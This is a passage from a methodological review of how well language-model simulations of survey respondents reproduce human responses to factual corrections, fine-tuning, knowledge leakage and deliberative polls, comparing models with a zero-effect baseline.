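Researchers can use an equivalence test to judge whether a simulated effect is close enough to the real one. They choose a margin, the largest difference they will tolerate, and the simulation passes if the data rule out a larger difference. The test has to allow for sampling error because the human experiment only estimates the real effect. The standard error describes how much that estimate would typically vary from one sample to another, and a 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

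The zero reference is wrong by exactly the size of the human effect. It therefore passes when

> |human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < margin

In a hypothetical experiment, a correction shifts opinion by 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.04, and the margin is 0.20 SD. A forecast of no effect passes because 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.116, which is less than 0.20. Researchers could calculate this from the human data before running a simulation.

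For an actual simulation, the formula uses the difference between the simulated and human effects instead of the human effect, and the standard error covers the uncertainty in both. The table assumes a standard error of 0.01 for the simulated effect, which makes the combined standard error about 0.041.

| Simulated effect (SD) | Error | Error + 1.645 × standard error | Passes at 0.20? | Passes at 0.10? |
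|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero reference) | 0.05 | 0.116 | Yes | No |
| 0.05 (correct) | 0 | 0.068 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 (twice too large) | 0.05 | 0.118 | Yes | No |
| −0.05 (wrong direction) | 0.10 | 0.168 | Yes | No |

Every row passes at a margin of 0.20, including a simulation in which people's opinions shift in the wrong direction, but only the correct simulation passes at 0.10.

Testing a simulation against a stricter margin requires a larger human experiment, because even a simulation that exactly matches the human estimate fails if 1.645 times that estimate's standard error exceeds the margin. Shao and colleagues calculate that an experiment with two equal groups needs about 136 people per group for a margin of 0.20 SD, and about 540 for a margin of 0.10 SD. In 63 percent of the 156 comparisons, the human data were too imprecise for any independent simulation to pass at 0.10 SD.

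With 700 people in each group, the zero reference passes at 0.20 SD whenever the measured effect is below about 0.11 SD. Most of the effects on immigration policy described earlier are that small, so a researcher could simulate those experiments and pass nearly all the tests without learning whether the simulated group responds to facts.

### What the reanalysis found

Shao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the zero reference on all 156 comparisons, using a margin of 0.20 SD.

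| | Zero reference passes | Zero reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 passes | 42 | 16 | 58 |
| GPT-4 fails | 30 | 68 | 98 |
| Total | 72 | 84 | 156 |

Always predicting zero passed on 72 comparisons, while GPT-4 passed on 58. Both passed on 42 comparisons.

The zero reference has an unfair advantage because it contains no random noise. Shao and colleagues therefore calculated how often a simulation would pass if its true effect were always zero but its output were as noisy as GPT-4's. It would pass about 61 times, slightly more often than GPT-4. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but either way, the number of passes provides no evidence that GPT-4 responded to the treatments.

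The 16 comparisons where GPT-4 passed and the zero reference failed are evidence that GPT-4's predictions contain information about which treatments work, as the correlation also indicates. The unresponsive simulation would be expected to produce only 1.58 such comparisons. The difference of 14.4 has a 95 percent interval from 5.9 to 24.0, and the excess persisted when the researchers changed how they measured uncertainty and scaled the effects. After rescaling, GPT-4 passed on 76 comparisons, 22 of which the zero reference failed.

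Shao and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory because they added it after seeing the results of their own experiments. They chose the margin themselves, based on a common convention for a small effect, and used the same margin for every comparison. If researchers could instead choose the most favorable margin for each comparison after seeing the predictions, the unresponsive simulation would be expected to beat the zero reference on about 49 comparisons, compared with 63 for GPT-4.

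The 16 successes also come from the part of the archive where the human effect is fairly large or the estimate is imprecise, because the zero reference fails at 0.20 SD only there. They therefore provide little evidence of how well GPT-4 predicts precisely measured effects of 0.05 or 0.10 SD, the range where the effects of many factual corrections fall.

Simpler scores also need to be compared with the same baseline. One such score is how often the simulation and the human experiment agree on whether an effect is statistically significant. In this archive, 93 of the 156 human effects were not significant, so always predicting zero would agree with the human result 60 percent of the time. GPT-4's predictions agreed on 91 or 110 comparisons, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated their uncertainty. *The AI interviewer* mentions a study by Chen and colleagues that reached about 78 percent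 accuracy on 276 field experiments in economics. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how a constant guess would have scored on the same experiments.

### Training a model on past experiments

Nobody had trained GPT-4, a general-purpose model, specifically for this task. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models, meaning they trained existing models further on examples of the task. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments. They trained the models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

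The main measure was the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers to each question, which is zero when the two are identical. According to the published abstract, fine-tuning an open model with 14 billion parameters made its answers 36 percent closer to the real distributions in unseen studies, and 15 percent closer than those of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model than GPT-4. Another version of the paper gives these figures as 26 and 13 percent.

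In that version, the model's average distance before fine-tuning was 0.205, no better than treating every possible answer as equally likely (0.203). Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.151. The researchers estimate that the lowest achievable distance is 0.125, roughly what a second sample of real people would get.

At the same time, the accuracy of predictions of individual people's answers fell slightly, from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. This can happen because, when answers vary widely, guessing the average for everyone gives a smaller error per person than making guesses that vary as much as real answers do. But guessing the average for everyone fails to reproduce the variation found in a real group.

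The gains were larger when the model had been trained on part of the same study. When Kolluri and colleagues trained a smaller model on three quarters of the conditions (the different texts that participants could receive) and tested it on the rest, the distance fell by 71 percent. It fell by 49 percent when they held back some of the questions instead. They suggest that language models may capture how a treatment changes answers but be wrong about the answers people would give without it, so training on the same question helps.

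The 71 percent improvement has another possible explanation. Most treatments in survey experiments change answers only a little, so a model that had learned how people answered a question in the other conditions could come very close by repeating that distribution for a new condition, without having learned anything about the new text. Such a forecast would be the counterpart of the zero reference here. A baseline that treats all answers as equally likely is much easier to beat. Without the tougher baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from predicting the response to a treatment and how much comes from matching how people already answered the question.

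SocSci210 contains only closed questions put to Americans, so it provides no direct evidence about the German or Italian experiments on immigration. Fine-tuning reduced the gap between the best- and worst-predicted demographic groups by 10.6 percent. Most of what the model learned came from the first tenth of participants in each study, so more answers from the same experiments seem to add little, at least for models of this size.

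Accuracy varies considerably from task to task. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on 160 psychology experiments. Fine-tuning consistently improved its accuracy. But the fine-tuned model explained just under 10 percent of the variation in human behaviour on some tasks and over 90 percent on others, so an average over many tasks would be a poor guide to performance on a new one.

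Fine-tuning also doesn't remove the ambiguity that Gui and Toubia identified. They trained GPT-4o-mini on their price survey, leaving out one group of products at a time, and tested it on that group. The average error fell to 0.13 with ordinary instructions and to 0.11 when the instructions explained the experiment in both training and testing. They then added Amazon purchase records, in which prices were not random, to the training data. The error rose to 0.23 with ordinary instructions, but was 0.12 when the instructions explained the experiment in both stages.

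### Newer models and real answers

Most of these results come from models that are now old. Testing newer ones fairly is difficult because their training data may describe the experiments, or they can look them up. According to Technology Networks' *AI Offers New Ways To Simulate Human Subjects in Social Science Research*, Hewitt thinks researchers may need archives of unpublished studies to test future models. Shao and colleagues tested a 2026 model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on two experiments about climate norms. It passed three of four equivalence tests on people's intentions, but the zero reference also passed those three.

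Researchers can also use simulations without having to trust them. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, propose running a real randomized experiment on some people while generating predictions for many more. The real answers then correct the predictions. In the simplest version of this idea, the estimate is

> simulated effect for everyone + (human effect − simulated effect) for those who really took part

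If the simulated effect is 0.20 SD both for everyone and for the participants, but the human effect among the participants is 0.10 SD, the estimate is 0.20 + (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.10 SD, which removes the exaggeration. When the predictions track individual answers closely, the estimate is also more precise than one based on the human data alone. Van Loon and Kanopka show that under suitable designs the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The method still requires a human experiment on the same question, so it can't forecast how a group would respond to a fact that none of its members have been shown yet.

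## Do simulated respondents correct a misperception as real ones do?

A correction can only change the mind of someone who holds the wrong belief. Most participants in the immigration experiments did. Americans in the five-fact experiment, for example, estimated the immigrant share at 35 percent on average, when it was 13. The true figure probably appears many times in a language model's training text. To simulate someone who has never seen it, the model has to keep it from influencing both that person's estimate and their opinions.

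Knowledge leakage occurs when facts that the described person does not know influence the model's simulated answer. It is easy to spot in an estimate, because a simulated group that already puts the share at the true 13 percent has no misperception to correct. Leakage is harder to spot in an opinion, because the model may give the 35 percent estimate that suits the persona and still answer the policy question like someone who knows the real share.

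The invented group A illustrates how leakage would affect a predicted shift. Its members believe the immigrant share is 30 percent when it is 14 percent. When they see the true figure, they move their estimate halfway to it, and their opinion shifts by 0.05 points for each percentage point the estimate changes.

| Leakage into the opinion | Share the opinion is based on, before | Opinion before | Opinion after | Shift |
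|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 7.0 | 6.6 | −0.4 |
| Half | 22% | 6.6 | 6.4 | −0.2 |
| Full | 14% | 6.2 | 6.2 | 0 |

Leakage makes the correction look weaker than it is. It also lowers the opinion before the correction, so a researcher who compares the simulated 6.2 with the real 7.0 would notice the error. But if the model also makes the group 0.8 points too hostile for some unrelated reason, the two errors cancel. The simulated baseline then matches the real one exactly, even though the simulation does not respond to the correction at all.

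### Simulated people who know too much

An early sign of the problem came from questions with no political content. When many people guess a quantity, such as the weight of an ox, their guesses usually scatter widely even if the median is close to the truth. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) asked simulated people, described only by a title and a surname, ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult human has.

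With the most advanced OpenAI models of the time, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, even to obscure questions such as the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). Aher and colleagues called this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They did not see it in earlier GPT models and suggested that it might come from the extra training that makes newer models more truthful, though they did not test this. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old wondering how far away the moon is, the child in the story correctly worked out that the trip would take 166 days at 60 miles per hour.

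Those models are old, and a surname gives a model almost no information about what a person knows. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used far more detailed personas, built from each real person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality and cognitive tests. A model then predicted the same person's answers in 19 new studies. On questions with objectively correct answers, these "digital twins" still tended to show perfect knowledge, unlike the people they represented.

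Across all the studies, the long personas predicted people's answers no more accurately than personas containing only 14 demographic facts, although they were somewhat better at capturing how people differ from one another. Even with five hundred answers, a persona may not include what the person believes about the fact in question.

Peng and colleagues also found signs that models draw on published research. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. Similarly, a model that has read that correcting people's beliefs about immigration has little effect on their opinions might leave its simulated opinions unchanged for that reason alone.

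### Telling the persona that it does not know

A simple remedy is to tell the model that the person doesn't know the fact. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow such an instruction. They asked personas to rate little-known products and organisations on a scale from 1 to 7. These ratings have no correct answer, so the researchers needed another way to tell when they had been influenced by knowledge the persona was supposed to lack.

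The researchers gave each real item an invented twin with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the food supplement psyllium husk. They discarded any twin that at least one tested model labelled as familiar, which removed 697 of 1,158 candidates. A persona that answers as if it had never heard of either item should rate the two about the same. A difference suggests that the model's knowledge of the real item affected the rating.

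The experiment had 145,560 trials on five models from OpenAI and Google. The main comparison used 88 real items with favourable documented facts. Even when the instructions stated that the person had never heard of the item, the models rated these items 0.32 points higher than their twins (95 percent interval 0.24 to 0.41). The difference ranged from 0.19 to 0.41 points across the five models.

Asking the personas what they knew would not have revealed this. In a separate check on 24 real items, two of the models, under the same instruction, each answered 96 questions about whether the persona knew the item, and neither answered yes to any of them.

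On average, the models rated the 90 items with unfavourable facts about the same as their twins, but the gap in ratings varied greatly between types of item.

| Type of item | Real item minus twin, favourable facts | Real item minus twin, unfavourable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.29 | −0.57 |
| Food additives | +0.51 | −0.15 |
| Skincare | +0.32 | +0.16 |
| Supplements | +0.33 | +0.18 |
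| Brands | +0.51 | +0.63 |
| Civic organisations | +0.05 | +0.24 |
| All | +0.32 | +0.08 |

Lee and colleagues explain this by separating two things that can leak into the ratings. Familiarity, the sense that an item is real, should raise ratings whatever the facts about the item are. Content, meaning those facts, should raise ratings of favourable items and lower ratings of unfavourable ones. If each effect is equally strong for both kinds of item, half the sum of the two differences measures familiarity and half the gap between them measures content. For household chemicals, familiarity is −0.14 points and content is 0.43. For brands, familiarity is 0.57 and content is −0.06.

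The wording of the questions may be the reason. The chemicals question asked how safe they were, which is what the documented facts concern, while the brands question asked how likely the person was to buy from the company. Lee and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results, and they could not separate the effect of the wording from that of the type of item because the two varied together. Still, a check that averages over many questions could miss leakage in opposite directions.

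The study had no human comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the 0.32 points is a mistake. Real people who have never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb, perhaps because it sounds more like a real product. The invented names also seem to contain hints, since without any persona the models rated the twins of favourable items 0.79 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones.

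The instruction seems to suppress most of the models' knowledge. Expert personas, which could use what the model knew, rated favourable items at least 2.8 points higher than unfavourable ones. But corrections have small effects on opinions, so even a small leak could matter. If ratings have an SD of 1.5 points, a 0.32-point leak is about 0.2 SD, which is larger than most shifts in immigration policy views found in experiments. Lee and colleagues did not correct any belief, so their study doesn't show how much leakage would change a treatment effect.

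### Giving the persona the respondent's own estimate

Researchers can tell the model which wrong answer a person gave, instead of telling it that she lacks the right one. Shao and colleagues did this when they tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on two climate-norm experiments. Before running the simulation, they registered the main comparisons and the rules for passing them.

Both experiments corrected beliefs about what other people think. Peter Andre and colleagues told a random subset of 4,003 Americans that 79 percent of Americans think people in the country should try to fight global warming. They then asked participants about their intentions to express their views on the issue publicly. Sandra Geiger and colleagues studied 3,361 people in 11 countries who believed in climate change. They told some participants how widespread that belief was in their own country and asked participants how much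 they intended to discuss climate change.

Each persona contained the answers a real respondent gave before the treatment, including her estimate of what others think. The model answered the main question twice with the treatment text and twice with the control text, and the researchers averaged each pair.

So the simulated group starts with the same misperceptions as the real one. If a respondent thought only 50 percent of Americans wanted to fight global warming, her persona starts with the same estimate. The model doesn't have to infer the size of her error from her age and politics.

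Separate evidence suggests that simulations depend on the initial opinion the model starts from. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), six models simulated 391 people in Britain who read online comments about topics such as a universal basic income. Given each person's actual initial opinion, five of the six models predicted later opinions without a consistent error in one direction. When the models had to generate the initial opinion from demographic and personality traits, all six failed.

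Shao and colleagues also tested Sonnet's recall of the Andre experiment. Sonnet recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts, but it did not reproduce the published figure when asked about the norm without a persona. Leakage of the true figure was therefore less of a risk than it would be with the immigrant share.

#### Results from the United States

The table shows the results for Andre and colleagues' experiment. The belief measure is an index of six questions about norms for particular climate actions. A positive shift means stronger intentions to speak out or a belief that climate action has more support.

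| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in intentions (SD) | 0.007 | 0.028 |
| Average shift in beliefs (SD) | 0.351 | 0.065 |
| Belief gradient | −0.182 | −0.162 |

Intentions barely moved in either group. That agreement is weak evidence for the simulation, because a forecast of no effect would also have passed the test.

The belief gradient is more informative. It measures how much the change in a person's belief differs with each additional unit of misperception, which Shao and colleagues define as the person's estimate minus the true figure, in SDs of the estimates. Someone who underestimates support for climate action has a negative misperception and should raise her estimate when she learns the truth, so the gradient should be negative. Each additional SD of underestimation went with a belief change that was 0.182 SD larger in the real group and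 0.162 SD larger in the simulated group.

A forecast of no change would have a gradient of zero, so the nonzero gradient shows that Sonnet's answers depended on how wrong each persona had been. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment, the simulated gradient (−0.096) was also close to the real one (−0.081).

But the average simulated belief change in the United States was less than a fifth of the real one. This comparison was not one of the main registered tests, and Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise it after seeing the results. Still, the shortfall is too large to put down to chance, with a 90 percent interval of 0.24 to 0.34 SD.

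### How the gradient can match when the average does not

A gradient is the slope of a line, and two lines can have the same slope at different heights. For each person, the effect of the information on her beliefs is roughly

> belief change = a + g × misperception

where g is the gradient and a is the change in someone whose estimate was already correct. The average change in the group is a plus g times the average misperception. Both groups have the same average misperception and nearly the same g, so most of the difference between them has to come from a.

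Suppose the average respondent underestimated support by one SD. This number is invented, but Shao and colleagues report the gradients and average changes below.

| Respondent's estimate | Real belief change (SD) | Simulated belief change (SD) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.17 | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| 1 SD too low (average) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| 2 SD too low | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The simulated respondents fall short by about the same amount whether their first estimate was right or badly wrong. A different average misperception would change the two middle columns, but the difference would still come mainly from a. For any average underestimate of up to two SD, the gradient accounts for at most 0.04 SD of the shortfall.

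One possible reason is that the message affects real people in ways unrelated to their error. When a survey draws attention to the fact that most Americans want to fight global warming, even someone who already knew this may infer that more of them take particular actions. The model may not reproduce that inference, or its simulated respondents may already give high answers to those questions without the message. The results described here don't distinguish between these explanations.

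Careless estimates may also explain part of it. People answer survey questions quickly, so some of the variation in their estimates is noise. If half of the variation is noise, the measured gradient between people's errors and their belief changes will be only about half as steep as the true one. In the invented case, a true gradient of −0.35 would be measured as about −0.18, and would account for the whole average change of 0.35 SD. A model probably treats the estimate written in a persona as exact, so its gradient would not shrink in the same way. The two gradients could then match even though real people respond about twice as strongly to their errors as simulated respondents do.

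The average changes also cast doubt on the agreement about intentions. If the message affects intentions only through the belief it corrects, dividing the shift in intentions by the shift in beliefs gives a rough measure of how much that belief matters to the intention. This ratio is about 0.43 for the simulated respondents (0.028 divided by 0.065) and 0.02 for the real ones. Using the upper end of the margin of error for the real respondents' intentions raises their ratio to only about 0.18.

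The simulation may therefore have made two errors that offset each other: the message changed its respondents' beliefs too little, but their intentions shifted too much for a given change in belief. If their beliefs had moved as far as those of real people, and the ratio of intention change to belief change had stayed the same, their intentions would have moved by about 0.15 SD, well outside the real margin of error. If this explanation is right, then in terms of the three factors, the simulation closed too little of the gap and gave the fact too much weight.

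### How the other models did

Shao and colleagues also tested several open-weight models. To pass the registered test of the belief gradient, a model only needed a gradient clearly below zero. In Andre and colleagues' experiment, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral passed with gradients between −0.032 and −0.045, at most a quarter the size of the human gradient. GLM failed on that experiment, and OLMo failed on Geiger and colleagues'.

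No model's answers to the belief questions changed as much as people's did. The average change ranged from −0.075 to 0.197 SD across the five models that answered them. Sonnet's gradient was the closest to the human one, but its average change was not the largest, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

The test of intentions was even easier to pass. Qwen and Gemma predicted that the message would weaken people's intentions to speak out, by 0.017 and 0.019 SD, while the human estimate was a rise of 0.007 SD. Both models still counted as "calibrated" under the registered rules because all three effects were close to zero.

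A model could also produce a good (that is, negative) gradient simply by moving its answers towards any number it reads, because the persona states one number and the treatment text states another. Shao and colleagues ask how to tell a response to the message's content from a response to its wording or the format of the number, and suggest that future studies compare the real message with a matched sham message.

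### From climate norms to immigration and crime

The climate experiments test how a correction changes a belief, but they don't show whether a simulation can predict a shift in moral opinion. They corrected beliefs about what other people think, which can influence someone who wants to fit in even if it has no bearing on her own values. The share of immigrants or the murder rate couldn't influence her through that wish. The experiments also measured people's intention to speak about climate change, which can change while their views on it stay the same.

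The human results resemble those on immigration in one respect, which is that beliefs moved much more than the outcome that might have depended on them. The climate experiments are therefore a poor test of how well a simulation predicts that outcome. A simulation in which intentions never change would look accurate here, but it would be wrong wherever a correction does have an effect, as the five facts about immigrants did among Republicans.

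Leakage is also likely to be a bigger problem for immigration and crime. Sonnet did not reproduce the climate norm when asked directly, but current models' training data almost certainly included the official immigrant share and the long fall in American homicide rates. It would help to give each persona the respondent's own estimate, which some experiments, including the five-fact one, recorded before the correction. This would set the persona's stated belief, but Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the true figure could still influence its other answers.

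No published study appears to have given simulated respondents a correction about immigration or crime and reported how their shift compares with real respondents' shift, although the archive of 70 survey experiments may include some such corrections.

The closest studies change something other than a factual belief. *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) simulates an experiment on political blame, using 7,286 personas from 14 European countries and Israel. Each persona read a news article forecasting economic trouble. One version gave only the facts, and the others blamed immigrants, political elites or both. The study therefore tests the response to blame, not to a correction of beliefs about how many immigrants there are or what they are like.

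In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) include a case in which simulated people read statements for or against immigration enforcement. They wanted to know whether changing the text also changes who the simulated person is, the problem that Gui and Toubia found with prices. They did not set out to compare the answers with those of real people.

To check this, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated person about something the text could not change in a real person, such as race. They add up the differences in how often each answer appears in the two versions and divide by two. Suppose 50 percent of simulated respondents say they are Democrats after the control text and 60 percent do after a correction about immigration, while the share of Republicans falls from 50 to 40 percent. The result is (10 + 10) / 2, or 10 percentage points. Reading one figure is unlikely to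 change a real person's party, so the model is probably simulating different people in the two versions. Some of the predicted shift in opinion would then come from that difference. Small differences can also arise by chance, so the check needs many answers per persona.

Lin and colleagues found that adding details to the persona reduced the problem when those details were directly relevant to the text and the question. Less relevant details helped inconsistently and sometimes made the problem worse. For a correction, a person's own estimate of the figure is a highly relevant detail.

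## Do simulated groups move as real ones do after reading arguments and evidence?

People usually meet a fact inside an argument, alongside other facts and someone's view of what follows from them. Three recent tests compared simulated and real groups in this setting, using two deliberative polls and a set of comments from an online forum. They show whether a simulated group that receives new information about a subject moves in the same direction as a real one, and by the same amount. None isolates a single factual premise, so they can't show how much weight a group gives to one fact.

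### What a deliberative poll measures

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and resources to consider it properly. In the procedure described in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens and give them balanced reading material. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. Then the organisers survey them again.

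*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a 2019 event in which more than 500 registered US voters spent a long weekend deliberating on five major issues, while a control group answered the same questions. The participants' policy views became less polarized, and their hostility towards the other party fell considerably. According to Stanford News (2021), Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of 49 policy proposals and moved closer on 22 of those, significantly so on 19.

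Everyone who attends a deliberative poll gets facts, arguments, access to experts and a weekend with people who disagree. Unlike an information-provision experiment, the poll therefore can't show which of these caused a change in opinion.

### Simulating America in One Room

Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, built a persona for each of 526 participants from 13 traits, such as party, age, income and state. A model answered each question as that person, then answered it again in response to a new prompt that began with a briefing on the issues and did not include its first answer. The personas did not include the participants' real opinions, so the opinions before the briefing came from the models.

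The test used 72 questions: 47 on policy, 9 on facts, 7 on values, 5 on the opposing party and 4 on people's sense of their own political influence. GPT-5.1 answered all 72 for all 526 personas. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 20 for all the personas, and the other three models answered 20 for 100 personas.

The main results concern the five questions about the opposing party, with answers from 0 to 10. A negative change means less hostility.

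| | Average change | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| Zero reference | 0 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.1's personas became more hostile, which resembles the backfire effect that researchers have rarely found in real people. Three other models' personas shifted in the right direction but five to seven times too far, and DeepSeek V3's barely shifted. A forecast of no change was closer to the real result than any of the five models, though only trivially closer than DeepSeek V3.

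The averages have a flaw, which shows up when the five statements appear separately.

| Statement about "those people" | Real participants | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know enough | −0.01 | +1.28 | −1.18 |
| They believe some untrue things | −0.30 | +0.46 | −2.37 |
| They aren't thinking clearly | −1.41 | +0.17 | −3.25 |
| They have good reasons, but the other side has better ones | +1.01 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
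| They look out for their own interests | −0.35 | +0.67 | +0.13 |

Agreeing with the fourth statement is a sign of respect, so more agreement means less hostility. Wali and Tayyab note this, but they average the statement with the others without reversing its scores. With the scores reversed, the real change is −0.62, GPT-5.1's is +0.53 and Gemini's is −1.31. GPT-5.1 still moves the wrong way, but Gemini now overshoots by a factor of about two instead of more than six. Wali and Tayyab don't break down the results by statement for the other three models, whose overshoot may also be smaller than it looks.

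#### Policy, facts and values

The policy questions are closer to moral opinion, and the models seem to do better on them. GPT-5.1's average change differed from the real change by 0.04 points, and Gemini's by 0.28. But GPT-5.1 moved in the opposite direction from people on 12 of the 47 questions.

The small average difference is weak evidence, because rises on some questions can cancel out falls on others. Individual answers changed far less in the GPT-5.1 simulation than among real participants. Real participants changed their policy answers by about 2 points on average, in either direction, and 48 percent of their answers changed by at least 2 points, compared with 8 percent of GPT-5.1's. Some of the human movement is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice.

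Wali and Tayyab don't report separate results for the nine factual questions and the seven about values. The factual results would be especially useful because they could show whether the personas learned what the participants learned, and so whether a wrong shift in opinion began with a wrong shift in belief.

### Moving after reading about pasta

Wali and Tayyab tested whether the content of the briefing mattered by replacing it with Wikipedia articles on the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility towards the other party fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, though these articles should not have changed it. The drop was about three and a half times the uncorrected average for real people after a weekend of deliberation.

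Human experiments usually give the control group an unrelated text, such as the football report in the homicide experiments. Simulations often compare a prompt that contains information with one that contains none, which is valid only if an irrelevant text doesn't change the answers. Here it did, so the shift after the policy briefing combines a response to its content with a response to having any text in the prompt. Subtracting the shift after the irrelevant text (the placebo) gives a rough estimate of the response to the content.

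| | After policy briefing | After irrelevant text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | −0.75 | +1.25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | −0.75 | −0.61 |

The correction reduces Gemini's response from more than six times the real change to about three times, using the same uncorrected average. It increases GPT-5.1's error, because the briefing had to offset a general drift towards less hostility before hostility could rise. The other three models had no irrelevant-text condition, so even DeepSeek's lack of movement could, in principle, be the sum of two effects that cancel.

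Subtraction assumes that a policy briefing, apart from its relevant content, shifts answers as much as an article about chess does. Testing several irrelevant texts of different lengths would show how much that shift varies. The human result needs a similar adjustment because Wali and Tayyab use the participants' change between surveys without subtracting any change in the control group.

### Did the simulated voters get the same treatment?

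Besides reading, the real participants took part in moderated small groups and heard competing experts, as Wali and Tayyab acknowledge among their limitations. Larry Diamond, one of the researchers behind the event, told Stanford News that participants got to know one another and developed empathy. Meeting supporters of the other party is an obvious possible cause of any change in what participants thought of them.

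A fair test of the models would therefore need a group of real people who only read the briefing, which Wali and Tayyab did not have. Such a group might have become less hostile, stayed the same or even become slightly more hostile, in which case GPT-5.1's error would shrink or disappear.

In the *DeliberationBench* experiment, 4,088 real Americans, rather than simulated ones, each talked to one of six language models, either about policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same directions as they had in the polls, and the control group showed no such pattern. But the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not narrow after the conversations (+0.03).

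Information and argument without other citizens reproduced part of the policy shift but not the convergence between parties. This evidence is indirect, because the conversations lasted only about ten minutes and the researchers measured policy views, not hostility. It still suggests that a briefing alone is a poor substitute for the weekend.

Wali and Tayyab simulated discussion by showing each persona comments from other personas. GPT-5.1's shift fell from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to the real change, but Gemini's overshoot grew from 6.5 to 18 times the real change. The lack of discussion may explain some of GPT-5.1's error, but simulating discussion does not help every model.

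#### The stereotype explanation

Wali and Tayyab attribute the failures to what they call self-sycophancy, in which the model conforms to its own stereotype of the persona and makes little use of the briefing. A stereotype of partisans as hostile to their opponents would explain why GPT-5.1 went wrong on four of the five questions about the other party but on only about a quarter of the policy questions. That difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

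Their best evidence comes from replacing "those people" with the name of a party. This version left out independents, who have no opposing party.

| | Change in views of the other party | Change in views of own party |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | +0.24 | −1.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.34 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.1 fits the explanation well, because its personas became harsher about their opponents and kinder to their own side. Wali and Tayyab say that Gemini shows the opposite stereotype, favouritism towards one's own party, but its result doesn't look like that. Four of the five statements are criticisms, so a rise should mean that the personas became more critical of their own party. Only a large rise on the one respectful statement could reverse that reading.

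Naming the party also made Gemini's response smaller. The same Democratic and Republican personas moved by about −1.5 points with the wording "those people", but by −0.34 with the party's name. A simpler explanation is that the model didn't always interpret "those people" as the opposing party. Each prompt contained only one question, and the phrase came right after a briefing that might have suggested other groups.

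Wali and Tayyab also gave Gemini's personas the opposite party label but kept their other traits. This changed the shift by 0.38 points for personas with Democrats' traits and by 0.13 points for those with Republicans' traits, and the smaller change could be due to chance. Across all versions, the shifts ranged from −1.49 to −1.87 points. Most of the movement happened whichever party label the persona had, which again means that a stereotype of that party can't be the main cause.

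The explanation is therefore plausible for GPT-5.1 and doubtful for Gemini. The treatment mismatch is a strong alternative explanation for GPT-5.1's wrong direction, but it can't explain why articles about pasta changed anyone's view of the other party. The models also had to answer with only a number, and GPT-5.1 ran with its reasoning turned off. Letting Gemini reason step by step removed its reversals on individual questions, but the model still overshot by a factor of nearly six.

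### The Shin-Kori nuclear poll

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) simulated the poll with six models, most of them released in 2026. They built 498 personas from the records of respondents to the first survey, chosen to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age. Each persona gave the person's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but initially left out their opinion.

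The simulated citizens answered a survey, read short summaries of both sides' arguments and answered again. They then discussed the question in groups of six for three rounds. The table gives the percentage of those choosing a side who favoured resuming construction. For the last column, each simulated citizen also received its real counterpart's first answer before the discussion, if that person had chosen a side.

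| | Before information | After materials | After discussion | After discussion, real first answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 51.4 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 52.8 |
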